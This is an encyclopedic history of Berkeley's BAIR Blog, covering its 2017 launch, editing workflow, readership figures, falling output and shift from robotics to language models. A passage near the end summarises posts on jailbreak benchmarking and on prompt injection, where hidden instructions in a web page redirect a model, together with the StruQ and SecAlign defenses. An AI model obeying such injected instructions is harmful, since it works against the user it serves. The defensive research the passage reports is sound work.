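# The BAIR Blog: history and editorial practice since 2017

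## The launch in 2017 and the first three years

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), a lab at the University of California, Berkeley that brings together the research groups of many faculty members, launched its public research blog, the BAIR Blog, in the summer of 2017. Members of the lab write posts about their own research, and an editorial board drawn from the lab solicits, edits and publishes them. Students do most of the work of running the blog.

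### Papers, preprints and posts

Artificial intelligence researchers publish their results mainly as conference papers and preprints. They submit a conference paper to an annual meeting, other researchers review it, and the organizers accept or reject it some months later. They release a preprint before or without that review, usually on the server arXiv, where it can be online within days.

When the blog began, conference submissions were rising and researchers were arguing over preprints. Jack Clark (2017), who wrote the weekly newsletter *Import AI* while working at OpenAI, reported there that the machine-learning conference NIPS had received 3,297 submissions that year, up from about 2,500 the year before. Clark also covered the argument over preprints. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in language processing, objected that arXiv encouraged people to post thin early papers to claim an idea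 first. Yann LeCun of Facebook defended open publishing because it spreads ideas quickly and frees researchers from the pressure of conferences. Clark favored preprints and thought the community would weed out bad papers over time.

A lab blog lets researchers leave out most of the proofs and experimental tables, explain why they took up a problem, show videos, and discuss several papers together. *hello world*, the first post on the Stanford AI Lab's blog, describes the aim as making the lab's work accessible "to an audience beyond the academic and technical community". Clark similarly saw Berkeley's blog as a way to help students and faculty explain their research to the general public.

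An early post on the BAIR Blog described research that also appeared as a preprint, a conference paper and a talk. Daniel Seita, a PhD student who later maintained the blog, had worked with the Berkeley professor John Canny and other students on Metropolis-Hastings, a standard algorithm for drawing samples from a probability distribution. At each step, the algorithm randomly changes the current sample and runs a test to decide whether to keep the change. The usual test goes through the whole dataset, which is slow when the dataset is large, so the Berkeley group devised a test that needs only a small batch of the data. They posted a preprint, and the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted the paper on June 12, 2017. The blog post came out in August, before Seita presented the paper in Sydney on August 14.

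Seita wrote at the time, in an entry now on the page *My Blog Posts, in Reverse Chronological Order*, that he had worried the post contained too much mathematics for the BAIR Blog. He went ahead because he thought that people need some mathematics to do AI and that the blog could use more variety in its subjects. The aim of reaching the general public was therefore loose from the start, and some early posts were demanding to read.

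### Dating the launch

The month of the launch comes from Seita, who wrote "We started the blog in July 2017" in *My Third Berkeley AI Research Blog Post* (2020), an entry on his personal site. He wrote this almost three years later, but he was well placed to know, since he was already on the editorial board in August 2017. He did not name who else "we" included.

Clark's newsletter is a second source from that summer. In *Issue 51*, Clark wrote that Berkeley "recently set up an AI blog" and linked to its "latest post", a piece on geometry and learning by Shubham Tulsiani and Tinghui Zhou. If that was the latest post, at least one came before it. Clark recommended another BAIR post, "Learning to Learn", in *Issue 52*.

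The newsletter's archive page gives no date for either issue, but both can be dated to within a few days from the news in them. In issue 52, Clark wrote that pictures of a security robot lying in a fountain had flooded the internet "last week". The robotics news site Robohub first listed that story on July 17, 2017. Issue 52 also has an advertisement for a conference whose early price would end on August 4. It therefore went out around July 24, and issue 51 around July 17.

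By the middle of July, the blog was running and had more than one post, which is consistent with Seita's date. Neither Seita nor Clark gives the day of the first post, and Clark's "recently" would fit either the last days of June or early July.

The first weeks were somewhat improvised. In early August, Seita reported that the editors had only just switched on comments, and that the blog had no post the previous week because many BAIR students were busy with conferences. This implies that the board was aiming for about one post a week. Each new post also went out as a tweet from BAIR's account, and Seita, who had always said he would never use Twitter, signed up to test the feature.

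### Republication by Robohub

The posts gained a second outlet in Robohub, which carries articles by its own contributors alongside pieces from university news offices and other blogs. The byline "BAIR Blog" first appears in Robohub's monthly lists on November 22, 2017, with a post on DART, a technique for imitation learning. In imitation learning a robot learns a task by copying demonstrations, which can go wrong when a small error takes it into a situation the demonstrator never encountered. Seita explains that DART addresses this problem by adding noise during the demonstrations, so that the training data cover a wider range of situations. Seita describes the post as an expansion of a research paper on DART from the same Berkeley lab.

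Robohub reprinted five more BAIR posts in December 2017, including one on keeping fast-moving vehicles safe in real time and one on physical objects altered to fool image-recognition systems. The pace then slowed, with one post in February 2018 and two in April. Eight more between June and mid-November brought the total to 17. Robohub was still reprinting BAIR posts in May 2019.

These lists are dated evidence that particular posts existed, but they are a poor guide to the blog's whole output because Robohub's editors chose posts for people interested in robots. Their 2017 lists omit both "Learning to Learn" and Seita's post on Metropolis-Hastings. The editors did not keep strictly to robotics, however. In August 2018 they took a post on when recurrent neural networks, a design for handling sequences, can do without recurrence.

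In the spring of 2018, Audrow Nash, a regular Robohub contributor, published items on the site under the titles of two BAIR posts it had already reprinted. One was the post on DART, and the other was about how robots can learn what a person wants when that person pushes and pulls them.

### Posts that joined several papers

Robohub lists Seita's second post, on depth sensing and deep learning, under October 24, 2018. He wrote it with Ken Goldberg, the professor whose lab he worked in, and three other members of the group. It differed in scope from his first post. According to *Bay Area Robotics Symposium, 2018 Edition* (2018), Seita's report on a regional meeting, it summarized key themes of the lab's research, and Goldberg commented on it in a talk there. Goldberg's comments are weak evidence of how outsiders received a post he co-wrote, but they do show a professor using a blog post as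 a public summary of his lab's work.

In May 2020, Seita and two co-authors published a post covering four papers on robots that handle fabric, two from Goldberg's lab and two from the lab of another Berkeley professor, Pieter Abbeel. Neither group had known what the other was doing. Seita recalled posting his preprint on fabric smoothing in September and, a few days later, watching the researcher Lerrel Pinto present essentially the same results.

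For the post, the authors sorted the four methods into a tree with two branches. In the model-free methods, the robot learns directly what to do, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. In the model-based methods, the robot first learns to predict the effects of its actions. One of these methods makes its predictions as images and the other in a compressed internal representation. Seita thought the comparison would show readers that there is no single way to approach a problem in robotics. It would have been harder to make in any of the four papers, because the two labs had written them separately.

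### The audience in May 2020

To mark the fabric post, Seita published some of the blog's statistics as of spring 2020. They are the fullest account of its early readership.

The mailing list had 5,878 subscribers, and 536 people had unsubscribed. If the first figure excludes those 536, about one in twelve of the people who had ever joined had left. On average, 41.0% of subscribers opened the email announcing a new post, and "a further 6.8%" clicked through to the blog.

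The last figure, 6.8%, could be the share of openers who clicked or the share of all subscribers who did. An open rate of 41.0% comes to about 2,400 people per mailing, so the mailing sent roughly 160 readers to the post if the figure counts only openers, and roughly 400 if it counts all subscribers. Seita's wording ("of them") favors the smaller number, but mailing-list software commonly reports clicks as a share of all messages delivered, and Seita may have copied such a figure.

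The mailing list explains only a small part of the traffic, whether it produced 400 clicks or 160. Seita's first two posts had each collected about 10,000 page views, so 400 clicks would be 4% of a post's views and 160 would be under 2%. The true share for those two posts was probably lower, because they came out in 2017 and 2018 and the list was still growing in 2019 and 2020. Some subscribers may have viewed a post several times, but repeat visits would have to be very frequent to account for the difference.

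Most readers must have arrived some other way, probably through BAIR's tweets, newsletters such as Clark's, search engines and links from the researchers' own pages. Seita did not say how many came from each source. The totals also leave out anyone who read a post on Robohub, since the blog's counter recorded only visits to its own pages.

Seita also reported the readers' countries and gender. The United States was well ahead of every other country, followed by India and China, and Singapore and Hong Kong also made the list despite their small size. The size of the American lead surprised Seita, who guessed that Google Analytics was counting Indian and Chinese citizens living in the United States as American readers. An estimated 85% of readers were male and 15% female, an imbalance he said the blog was trying to address.

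He also judged that a BAIR post gets more attention than the average research paper. That is easy to believe, given that a rather mathematical post got 10,000 views, but he had no comparable figures for papers, and a page view may last only a few seconds.

### The most-read post

Chelsea Finn's post on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) was by far the most popular up to then. Meta-learning trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. In an April 2018 entry on *My Blog Posts, in Reverse Chronological Order*, Seita explains the idea with a robot that stacks blocks. One task might be to stack blue blocks, another to stack red ones, and another to stack numbered blocks in the right order.

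The obvious approach is to look for a single set of model parameters, written θ, that gives a low total error over all the tasks. Seita had tried something like this with Atari games, and the resulting networks could not cope with new games unless he trained them further. MAML looks for a good starting point instead. For each task, the algorithm takes a small step from θ in the direction that most reduces that task's error L:

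θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here α is the step size and ∇L(θ) is the slope of the error at θ. The algorithm then measures the error at the adapted parameters θ′, using different examples from the same task, and adjusts θ to reduce the sum of these later errors. After enough rounds, one or a few steps from θ should be enough to learn a new task.

Finn's post was very probably the "Learning to Learn" that Clark recommended in July 2017. If so, it had been gathering views for nearly the whole life of the blog, which would have raised its total. But age cannot be the main reason for its lead, because Seita's post on Metropolis-Hastings was only a few weeks younger and ranked well below it.

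The subject mattered more, because MAML was already popular among researchers and Seita considered it a key reason Finn got a faculty position at Stanford, so many people had reason to look for a readable explanation. Before the blog's range of topics shifted, most of the other popular posts were about reinforcement learning, a Berkeley specialty.

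## How a post is solicited, edited and published

### Finding authors

The blog needed a steady supply of posts, and students did not always offer them. Seita wrote in *My Third Berkeley AI Research Blog Post* that he frequently emailed BAIR students and postdocs to request posts, and that he emailed women slightly more often to balance the authorship. He mentioned this while discussing the blog's readers, who were mostly male. He gave no count of male and female authors, so it is unclear whether the emails changed who wrote for the blog or who read it.

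Asking for posts was a large part of maintaining the blog. In his CV, Daniel Seita (2024) describes himself as its primary maintainer from 2017 to 2021, responsible for advertising and soliciting posts. He lists this work under university service, next to helping faculty review PhD applications, which suggests he did it in addition to his research.

Students had reasons to decline. Seita found that each of his three posts took significant effort, and he suspected he spent more time blogging than a PhD student should. The fabric post kept him busy for much of April 2020. A post also does little for a researcher's publication record. The numbered list of 27 papers on Seita's CV includes none of his BAIR posts.

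When other authors were busy, an editor could fill the gap, as Seita did with the Metropolis-Hastings post. After the week without a post in the summer of 2017, he felt "professionally" obligated, as a member of the editorial board, to keep the blog moving. He recalls in *My Blog Posts, in Reverse Chronological Order* that he took the chance to write something at once.

### From Google Doc to web page

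BAIR stores the blog's source files and instructions for its editors on GitHub. The instructions are undated and known from a mirror of the GitHub page. They include a figure caption from the Metropolis-Hastings post and sample output from Seita's computer, so Seita probably wrote at least part of them, in August 2017 or later. They are good evidence of how the board worked in his time, but later editors may have changed the procedure.

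The authors, who may be students, postdocs or faculty, write their text in a Google Doc and submit it with their images and animations. An editor pastes the text into a new file and formats it in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and emphasis. A program called Jekyll then builds the web page from that file.

The editor uploads images to a separate folder on the lab's web server to keep large files out of the GitHub repository, then writes a few lines of code for each one to set its width, center it and add an italic caption. Posts embed videos from YouTube. The editor also chooses a representative image and adds it, with the post's title, to the Twitter card, the preview that appears when someone tweets a link.

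The editor first opens the page on their own computer to check that the links work and the images appear, then uploads it to a preview site and sends the authors the link. The editor makes the changes the authors request, and the post is published only after they confirm that the preview looks good.

The editor merges the approved post into the separate version of the files that the public blog runs from, and keeps the post hidden until it is due. Comments also stay off until then because Disqus, the service that handled them, stored the first address where it found a comments section. Some of its alerts had sent people to preview copies of posts.

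After copying the files to the server, the editor changes the access settings on every new folder so that the public can read the post and other board members can edit it. Finally, the editor replaces the link to the post in three places in the announcement email and sends it to subscribers through the mailing service MailChimp.

Much of this is manual and easy to get wrong. The instructions contain repeated reminders about the access settings and an unfinished note about what to do when two versions of the files conflict. The writer admits to knowing no better way than to edit the same settings file for every post. The instructions include no step for sending a post to Robohub, so its editors presumably picked up posts on their own after publication.

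### Editing without peer review

Under BAIR's instructions, the only approval a blog editor must get is the authors' approval of the page preview. The editor does not have to judge whether the research is sound and new, as a conference reviewer would. The editor also does not have to check the experiments, consult an outside expert or find out whether a conference has accepted the research.

Editors may still have questioned what a post claimed. The instructions start from a finished Google Doc, and an editor could have commented on a draft or rejected it before that point. Seita worried that his own post was too mathematical, so he, at least, had a sense of what suited the blog. But he was thinking about the readers and the mix of subjects, and he did not mention checking whether the research was right. By comparison, SAIL, Stanford's AI lab, has authors confirm that their paper is a good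 fit before an editor takes on the draft.

Scientific criticism of the Metropolis-Hastings work came through the paper and the talk. At the conference in Sydney, John Duchi, a Stanford professor, asked Seita whether he could prove that the method converges to the correct distribution. Seita thought the question was too vague and that his answer had not satisfied Duchi. The blog post was already online, and BAIR's instructions did not require an editor to raise such a question before publishing it.

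### Who the editors were

Seita is the only editor whose dates of service are known. In May 2020, he hoped someone would "magically appear out of thin air" to take over maintaining the blog by the time he graduated. He received his doctorate in 2021 and moved to Carnegie Mellon University that September. His CV lists 2021 as his last year as maintainer. His successor's name is unknown.

The rest of the board is also unidentified, both in his time and now. The instructions refer to "the current BAIR blog editors" without naming them. Some early preview copies, they mention, were in folders with two other people's first names, so at least two others probably helped to produce posts. The Stanford AI Lab, by contrast, names its blog's faculty advisor and editors and thanks former editors.

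Besides the instructions, a new editor at BAIR needed to join a user group, because only its members could change the access settings on the server. The board had to ask the IT staff to add someone to the group. A handover therefore took some planning, which may be one reason Seita was thinking about a successor a year before he left.

### A post for a paper

Many posts on the blog are companion posts, which explain one or more papers by the same authors. A companion post can appear long after the research is public. Seita, Pan and colleagues posted *An Efficient Minibatch Acceptance Test for Metropolis-Hastings* on arXiv in October 2016. The blog post followed ten months later, after the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) had accepted the paper.

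The paper is a good example of what an author has to translate for a blog. Suppose that the current sample is θ and the algorithm proposes a new one, θ′. Let Δ be the logarithm of a ratio that compares the two, mainly by how well each fits the data. A positive Δ favors the new sample. The standard Metropolis test accepts θ′ with probability

min(1, e^Δ)

To calculate Δ exactly, the computer has to go through every data point. Seita and colleagues replaced this test with an established alternative, the Barker test, which accepts θ′ with probability

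1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Another way to carry out the Barker test is to draw a random number X from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal distribution, and accept θ′ if Δ + X is greater than zero. An estimate of Δ from a small batch of data already contains random noise, because it depends on which data points are in the batch, and this noise is roughly normal. The group used this noise as part of X and added a second random number, chosen so that the total noise follows the logistic distribution. If the estimate is too noisy for this to work, the algorithm adds more data to the batch.

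Earlier small-batch methods kept drawing data until there was enough to tell with confidence which side of the threshold Δ was on. When Δ was very close to the threshold, they could end up using the whole dataset. Seita and colleagues proved that, in a simple example, this happens with at least some fixed probability however large the dataset is, which limits how much time those methods can save. In their experiments, the new test used several orders of magnitude less data than the earlier methods. Its drawback is that the Barker test accepts fewer proposals than the Metropolis test. When Δ is zero, for example, the Barker test accepts only half of them, while the Metropolis test accepts them all.

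Some of this went into the blog post. The caption in BAIR's instructions belongs to a figure that plotted two acceptance functions, f and g, with the probability of accepting θ′ on the vertical axis. These were very probably the Metropolis and Barker tests. If so, readers of the post could see the choice that the method depends on in a picture that needs much less mathematics than the paper's derivation.

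After the post, UAI (2017) gave the paper an honorable mention for best student paper. Seita, Pan and colleagues (2018) then published a five-page version under the same title at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in a section for the best papers from other conferences.

### Posts that cover several papers

Seita's later posts were less closely tied to a single paper. Mike Danielczuk, who co-wrote the October 2018 post on depth sensing, lists it on his site as a 15-minute read. He describes it as explaining how researchers can combine new depth sensors and neural networks with training data that they generate quickly in simulation. The post applied this approach to grasping, handling cloth and segmentation (picking out the separate objects in an image).

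The fabric post of May 2020, which joined four papers, came out at a different stage of publication from the Metropolis-Hastings post, which appeared after UAI had accepted the paper. Seita had released his preprint on fabric smoothing in September 2019, but his CV lists the paper under IROS 2020, a robotics conference held that autumn. The CV also lists a paper on VisuoSpatial Foresight at RSS 2020, another robotics conference, held that summer. Ryan Hoque, who co-wrote the fabric post, was joint first author of that paper, which is probably the one in which the robot predicts the effects of its actions as images. Blog readers could therefore read about this work before it was presented at a conference.

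A few people usually wrote on behalf of a larger group. The fabric-smoothing paper had 14 authors, but Seita, Hoque and Wilson Yan wrote the post covering it and three other papers. Two of the Metropolis-Hastings paper's four authors, Seita and John Canny, wrote its post. This kept the writing manageable. It also meant that three people summarized and compared the work of many colleagues in the fabric post. The instructions required an editor to get approval only from a post's authors.

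### A post as an argument about the field

The blog has also published posts that argue for a view of AI as a whole, such as "The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems", which appeared on February 18, 2024. Matei Zaharia was the first of its eleven authors, many more than any of Seita's posts had. Its main claim, quoted in the reader's log *What I Read*, is that the best AI results increasingly come from "compound systems with multiple components" and not only from single models. A simple compound system might pair a language model with a search tool that finds documents for it before it answers.

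Seita and his co-authors could test the method in their Metropolis-Hastings paper by running it against earlier ones on the same data. One experiment cannot settle a claim about where the best results come from, because the answer depends on which systems the authors count and which results they consider the best. A blog suits such an argument because the authors can publish it while the trend is still under way, without having to present it as a new method.

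MLSys Radar's aggregator page, *BAIR*, lists "Adaptive Parallel Reasoning: The Next Paradigm in Efficient Inference Scaling" under May 8, 2026. The title combines a technique with a prediction about inference scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers a question, usually to get a better answer. The listing does not identify an accompanying paper.

BAIR's instructions allow posts like these because they do not require a post to be based on a paper. But the lack of peer review matters more when there is no paper. Readers who doubted Seita's account of the Metropolis-Hastings test could check the proofs and experiments in a paper that UAI's reviewers had already examined. When a post makes its own argument, readers have to judge it from the post and the work it cites.

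## Output and topics from 2019 to 2026

AIhub, a website that explains AI research to the public, regularly republishes BAIR Blog posts along with articles from other university labs. Its *BAIR blog* page lists the BAIR posts it has republished. The latest 90 run from 2019 to July 2026, long enough to show changes in the blog's output and topics. AIhub's *timeline*, a month-by-month index of everything on the site, gives exact dates for most of them.

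### A falling number of posts

AIhub's editors ran 24 BAIR posts in less than 11 months, from December 7, 2019 to October 27, 2020. They ran the next 30 over 17 months and the most recent 30 over 50 months, from May 3, 2022 to July 2, 2026.

| Year on AIhub | BAIR posts |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 27 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 14 or 15 |
| 2023 | 7 or 8 |
| 2024 | 6 |
| 2025 and 2026 (to November 6) | 7 |

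One post, on robots that move around and handle objects, reached AIhub between December 2022 and May 2023 and could belong to either year.

AIhub's dates can be weeks later than the originals. In 2024, AIhub ran the post on compound AI systems 26 days after it first appeared. It ran the May 2026 post on adaptive parallel reasoning on July 2, almost eight weeks after the original. Such delays can move a post from one year's count to the next, but they cannot explain a drop from 27 posts a year to six.

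A more serious problem is that AIhub didn't carry every post. Its editors left out Seita's fabric post in May 2020, and they were still omitting posts years later. The news aggregator daily.dev lists ten BAIR posts, starting with one on very large images that AIhub ran in April 2024. Three of the ten never appeared on AIhub: one on a small model that can call software functions, one on giving language models the backstories of imaginary people, and one on smoothing highway traffic with 100 autonomous vehicles. The aggregator lacks three posts that AIhub has, so the two lists together contain 13 posts from this period, of which AIhub carried ten. Even if all three posts missing from AIhub came out in 2024, that year's total would rise only to nine, a third of the 2020 figure, which is itself too low by at least one.

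AIhub's editors might also have lost interest in lab blogs generally. They republish a similar blog from Carnegie Mellon University, ML@CMU. Its posts on AIhub fell from 13 in 2020, two of them shared with BAIR, to nine in 2024, while BAIR's fell from 27 to six. A general loss of interest could therefore explain part of BAIR's drop, but probably not most of it.

The BAIR Blog very likely published much less in 2024 than in 2020, although the size of the decline is uncertain. The reasons are unknown. Seita stopped maintaining the blog in 2021, and a successor who asked for posts less persistently would have received fewer. But output kept falling for years after he left, so his departure is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Students may also have found quicker ways to publicize a paper, such as a project page or a thread on social media.

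Posting picked up in spring 2026 after the earlier decline. Feeder, a service for following websites, has a page titled *The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Blog* that showed three posts from roughly March to early May, about the pace of 2021. AIhub ran all three, but by November 6 it had run nothing newer from the blog.

### From robots to language models

The table below gives a rough count of posts by subject, based on their titles. A post is listed under reinforcement learning and robotics if its title mentions reinforcement learning or one of its methods, a robot, or the planning, control or imitation of actions. A post is listed under language models if its title mentions a language model or chatbot, or a technique or attack specific to them.

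| Posts on AIhub | Total | Reinforcement learning and robotics | Language models | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2020 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| November 2020 to April 2022 | 30 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| May 2022 to early 2023 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Koala (spring 2023) to July 2026 | 20 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

The subject of some posts is unclear from their titles. "Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos", a post on a touch sensor and another on unsupervised meta-learning probably belong with reinforcement learning and robotics, which would bring the first row to 21. In the last row, a looser reading would raise the language model count to ten by adding the compound AI systems post and one on reasoning over many images, and the robot count to four by adding a post on following instructions. The three posts that AIhub left out change little, since two concern language models and one concerns reinforcement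 learning.

The blog's topics shifted abruptly toward language models in 2023. Until then, half or more of the posts had been about reinforcement learning and robotics. The only earlier title about a language model was "Does GPT-2 know your phone number?", which AIhub ran in February 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Koala, Berkeley's chatbot, followed within months.

The percentages make language models look like a bigger subject than they were. The blog published eight posts on them in more than three years, compared with 18 on reinforcement learning and robotics in little more than a year. Most of the change in the blog's character came from the drop in posts on those two older subjects.

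Another early subject was models people can read. Between June 2020 and July 2022, AIhub ran posts on decision trees, on turning neural networks into simpler wavelet models, on a software package for rule-based models, and on FIGS, a method meant to combine high accuracy with the readability of a small tree. Later authors wrote more about the natural sciences, including posts on proteins, the shapes of molecules and the design of imaging systems.

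### Learning from stored data

Many of the reinforcement learning posts dealt with the large number of trials a robot needs to learn by trial and error, which are slow and can break the robot. In offline reinforcement learning, the robot learns instead from a fixed record of what other robots or people did.

This is harder than it sounds. Many algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. For each recorded step, the algorithm moves its estimate toward

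r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every action a′ the robot could take next. Researchers call this temporal-difference (TD) learning because it corrects one estimate with another made a step later.

A robot that can experiment will eventually try an action it has overrated, earn a poor reward and lower its estimate. If a robot instead learns only from a fixed record that does not contain the action, nothing corrects the mistake. Taking the maximum over the estimates tends to select such overrated actions, and the error then spreads to the estimates for earlier steps.

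Researchers also need a fair way to compare solutions. If each group collects its own data, a higher score could come from a better algorithm or from easier data. D4RL, a benchmark by Justin Fu and colleagues, addressed this with shared datasets. AIhub ran the post about it on August 17, 2020. The robotics society IEEE RAS later listed the paper, under benchmarks and libraries, among robot-learning publications from 2019 to 2022 with many citations per year.

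D4RL was part of a long series on offline reinforcement learning. AIhub ran a post on data-driven reinforcement learning in January 2020, one on using stored data to speed up later trial and error that October, and one on conservative algorithms in February 2021. A conservative algorithm lowers its estimates for actions that the data do not support. In May 2022 AIhub ran a post comparing offline reinforcement learning with imitation learning and another on an offline method without TD learning. A further post on learning without TD followed after May 2025, so the blog was still covering the problem after its turn to language models.

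Work on predicting the effects of actions also continued. Feeder describes GRASP, the subject of a spring 2026 post, as a "gradient-based planner" for a world model, which is a learned model of how an environment changes. A planner of this kind starts with a guess at a sequence of actions. The world model predicts where those actions lead, and the planner measures the distance D between that outcome and the goal. It then adjusts each action a by a small step in the direction that reduces D:

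a ← a − η∇D

where η sets the size of the step. Long plans are difficult because every prediction depends on the one before. Small errors add up, and the slope ∇D can become uselessly large or small on its way back through many steps. The post's title gives "longer horizons" as the aim.

### Koala

Berkeley researchers released Koala on April 3, 2023, according to the *Koala* entry in the software company Sapling's index of language models. They built it by further training Meta's LLaMA model on dialogues collected from the web. In their own tests, Koala did better than Alpaca, another model based on LLaMA.

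*Californian koala*, a short item in the Australian university newsletter Campus Morning Mail, highlighted the project's argument that high-quality data, rather than ever-bigger systems, might be the way to "safer, more factual and more capable models". The idea was attractive for a university lab, which could not match the largest companies' computing power.

The result against Alpaca only modestly supports the claim about data quality. Both models started from LLaMA, so the comparison points to their later training as the source of the difference. But the two projects used different data, and the result does not show which qualities of that data mattered. To test the claim properly, the researchers would have to vary the quality of the data while keeping its amount and the model's size fixed, then compare the gain with that from using a larger model.

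Koala had less influence than its place in AIhub's list might suggest. Far more people adopted Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA and released at about the same time. LLaMA's license also restricted Koala to research use. Sapling has since moved Koala to its archive.

### Reasoning in parallel

By 2026 the blog was covering how language models use their computing time. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, normally producing this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A hard problem can therefore take a long time, and the text can exceed the context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once.

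In parallel reasoning, the model splits the problem into threads that run at the same time, then combines their results. In the adaptive version, the model decides when to split. Parallel reasoning helps when a problem has several separate possibilities to check, but not when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Two papers report tests of the technique. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* tested it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With a context window of about 4,000 tokens, the method reached 83.4% accuracy, against 60.0% for the comparison method. Countdown suits the technique because a solver can try many combinations independently. A small window also favors threads because each has its own working space.

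In *ThreadWeaver* (2025), Lian and nine co-authors tried the idea on harder mathematics. Their model averaged 71.9% across the tests and scored 79.9% on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students. It was up to 1.53 times as fast on average, which cuts the waiting time by about a third. The saving is useful but much smaller than the number of threads might suggest, because some of the work still has to happen in sequence and the model must wait for its slowest thread before combining the results.

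The title of the May 2026 post calls the technique "the next paradigm", a claim these figures only partly support. They show that it can improve accuracy when space is limited and save time on competition mathematics. Whether it becomes the usual way to run reasoning models depends on how many everyday tasks can be divided as neatly.

### Safety, security and privacy

Nine of the 90 titles are plainly about safety, security, privacy or harm to society. One or two of these posts appeared each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the blog's total output was falling, their share rose from one post in 27 in 2020 to one in six in 2024. A broader definition would add a post on ChatGPT's treatment of different dialects and one on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it.

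The post with the widest scope was "Unsolved ML safety problems", from the fall of 2021. It was based on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which sorts the field's technical problems into four areas: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering a system toward what people want, and reducing the hazards of deploying it. Clark (2021) linked to both in his newsletter that October. He saw the paper as a continuation of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of expected problems from about five years before. He noted that the problems had become more pressing because companies had since put models such as GPT-3 on the open internet.

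Two of the safety posts were about memorization. A neural network should learn general patterns, but it can also store rare details from its training data, such as a person's phone number, and later repeat them. AIhub carried a post on testing for this in 2019, and the post about GPT-2 followed a little over a year later.

Several others dealt with systems that act or classify. They covered physically realistic attacks on reinforcement learning, the design of reinforcement learning systems that benefit society, and ways to keep a learned controller within situations it knows. A December 2023 post was about certified robustness, a guarantee that no change to an input below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer. Its authors used networks built from convex functions, for which the guarantee takes one line. Suppose the classifier raises an alarm whenever g(x) is positive. A convex function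 never drops below its tangent, so a change δ to the input leaves

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − ‖∇g(x)‖ ‖δ‖

and the alarm stays on as long as δ is smaller than g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖. The argument works in one direction only. It protects an alarm from attackers who want to silence it, but gives no such protection against false alarms.

The two latest safety posts are about chatbots. The first, which AIhub ran on September 9, 2024, covers the StrongREJECT benchmark and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Counting only how often the model stops refusing can overstate a jailbreak's success, because the model may agree to a harmful request and then give a useless answer. A good test also has to judge the content of the reply.

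In a prompt injection, an attacker targets a model's user by hiding instructions in a web page or document, which the model follows when it reads the text on the user's behalf. On May 6, 2025, AIhub republished a BAIR post on two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ uses structured queries to keep the user's instruction separate from outside data. SecAlign uses preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favor the one that follows the user's instruction over the one that follows the attacker's. Such defenses matter most in the compound systems that other BAIR authors had recommended a year earlier, where a search tool can bring in text that the user has never seen.

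## The blog's place among university lab blogs

Labs and institutes at several other American universities also run blogs where researchers explain their work. BAIR's blog is older than at least two of these. CILVR, a machine learning lab at New York University, launched its blog in July 2020. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies intelligence in brains and machines, started its Deeper Learning blog in late 2023, probably in November, according to the institute's *Kempner Timeline* (2026). Carnegie Mellon's machine learning blog was running by 2020, when AIhub was already republishing its posts. The start dates of the blogs at Stanford and UC San Diego are unknown. The launch post of the Stanford AI Lab (SAIL) Blog, signed by Andrey Kurenkov and Michelle Lee, has no date.

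The table compares how the blogs work. The San Diego entry comes from the UCSD ML Blog's own description, the Carnegie Mellon entry from the blog's own description on AIhub's *ML@CMU* page, and the Harvard entry from the institute's page for authors, *Submit to the Blog*.

| Blog | Editors | What it accepts | Intended pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIR | A board from the lab, mostly unnamed | Posts by lab members, with or without a paper | About weekly in 2017 |
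| Stanford (SAIL) | Five named editors, with faculty advisor Dorsa Sadigh | Posts about recent papers from the lab | Not stated |
| Carnegie Mellon | Not known | Research findings, perspectives on the field, updates | About every two weeks |
| UC San Diego | A board, with faculty advisor Kamalika Chaudhuri | Introductions to recent papers, explanations of techniques | Every week or two |
| NYU (CILVR) | Kyunghyun Cho, as temporary editor | Research posts, reviews of a subject, perspectives | Not stated |
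| Harvard (Kempner) | The director of communications takes pitches | New findings from a recent or forthcoming paper | Not stated |

The blogs' stated aims are a poor guide to how often they publish. A post every two weeks would come to 26 a year, but AIhub ran only nine from Carnegie Mellon in 2024 (it may have skipped some). In spring 2026, Feeder showed three Carnegie Mellon posts within a few weeks, one of them a round-up of the university's papers at a conference.

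Harvard's blog has no stated target, but a list from the Kempner Institute (2025) has ten posts between May 8 and October 9, 2025. Five came out in July, and none came out between August 5 and October 6. AIhub ran at most four BAIR posts in 2025. Even if AIhub missed several, Harvard's blog, which is six years younger, probably published more often than Berkeley's that year.

Harvard's researchers also work with a staff member, Deborah Apsel Lang, the institute's director of communications. They send her a short summary and the paper, and allow at least three working days for review and formatting. Labs without such a staff member depend on volunteers, who can be hard to find. In April 2026 the Texas AI Blog, a newer blog at the University of Texas, had an editor-in-chief, Max Rudolph, but its page still had placeholders for the other editors, the faculty advisor and the submission form.

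The Texas and San Diego pages introduce their editorial boards in the same words, so one lab may have copied the other or both may have used a common model. Nothing connects that wording to Berkeley, but a document does show BAIR's influence on Stanford's blog.

### Stanford's contributor guide

In their guide for contributors, the editors of the Stanford AI Lab's blog recommend a style "similar" to that of the BAIR Blog, which they link to, or of earlier posts on their own blog. Berkeley's blog therefore influenced Stanford's, at least in style. The guide's rules on what to accept are stricter than anything in BAIR's instructions for its editors, so Stanford's editors probably did not take those rules from Berkeley.

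Each post should have a co-author from the lab's faculty or affiliated faculty. When the blog began, the Stanford AI Lab had 34 such faculty members and hundreds of students.

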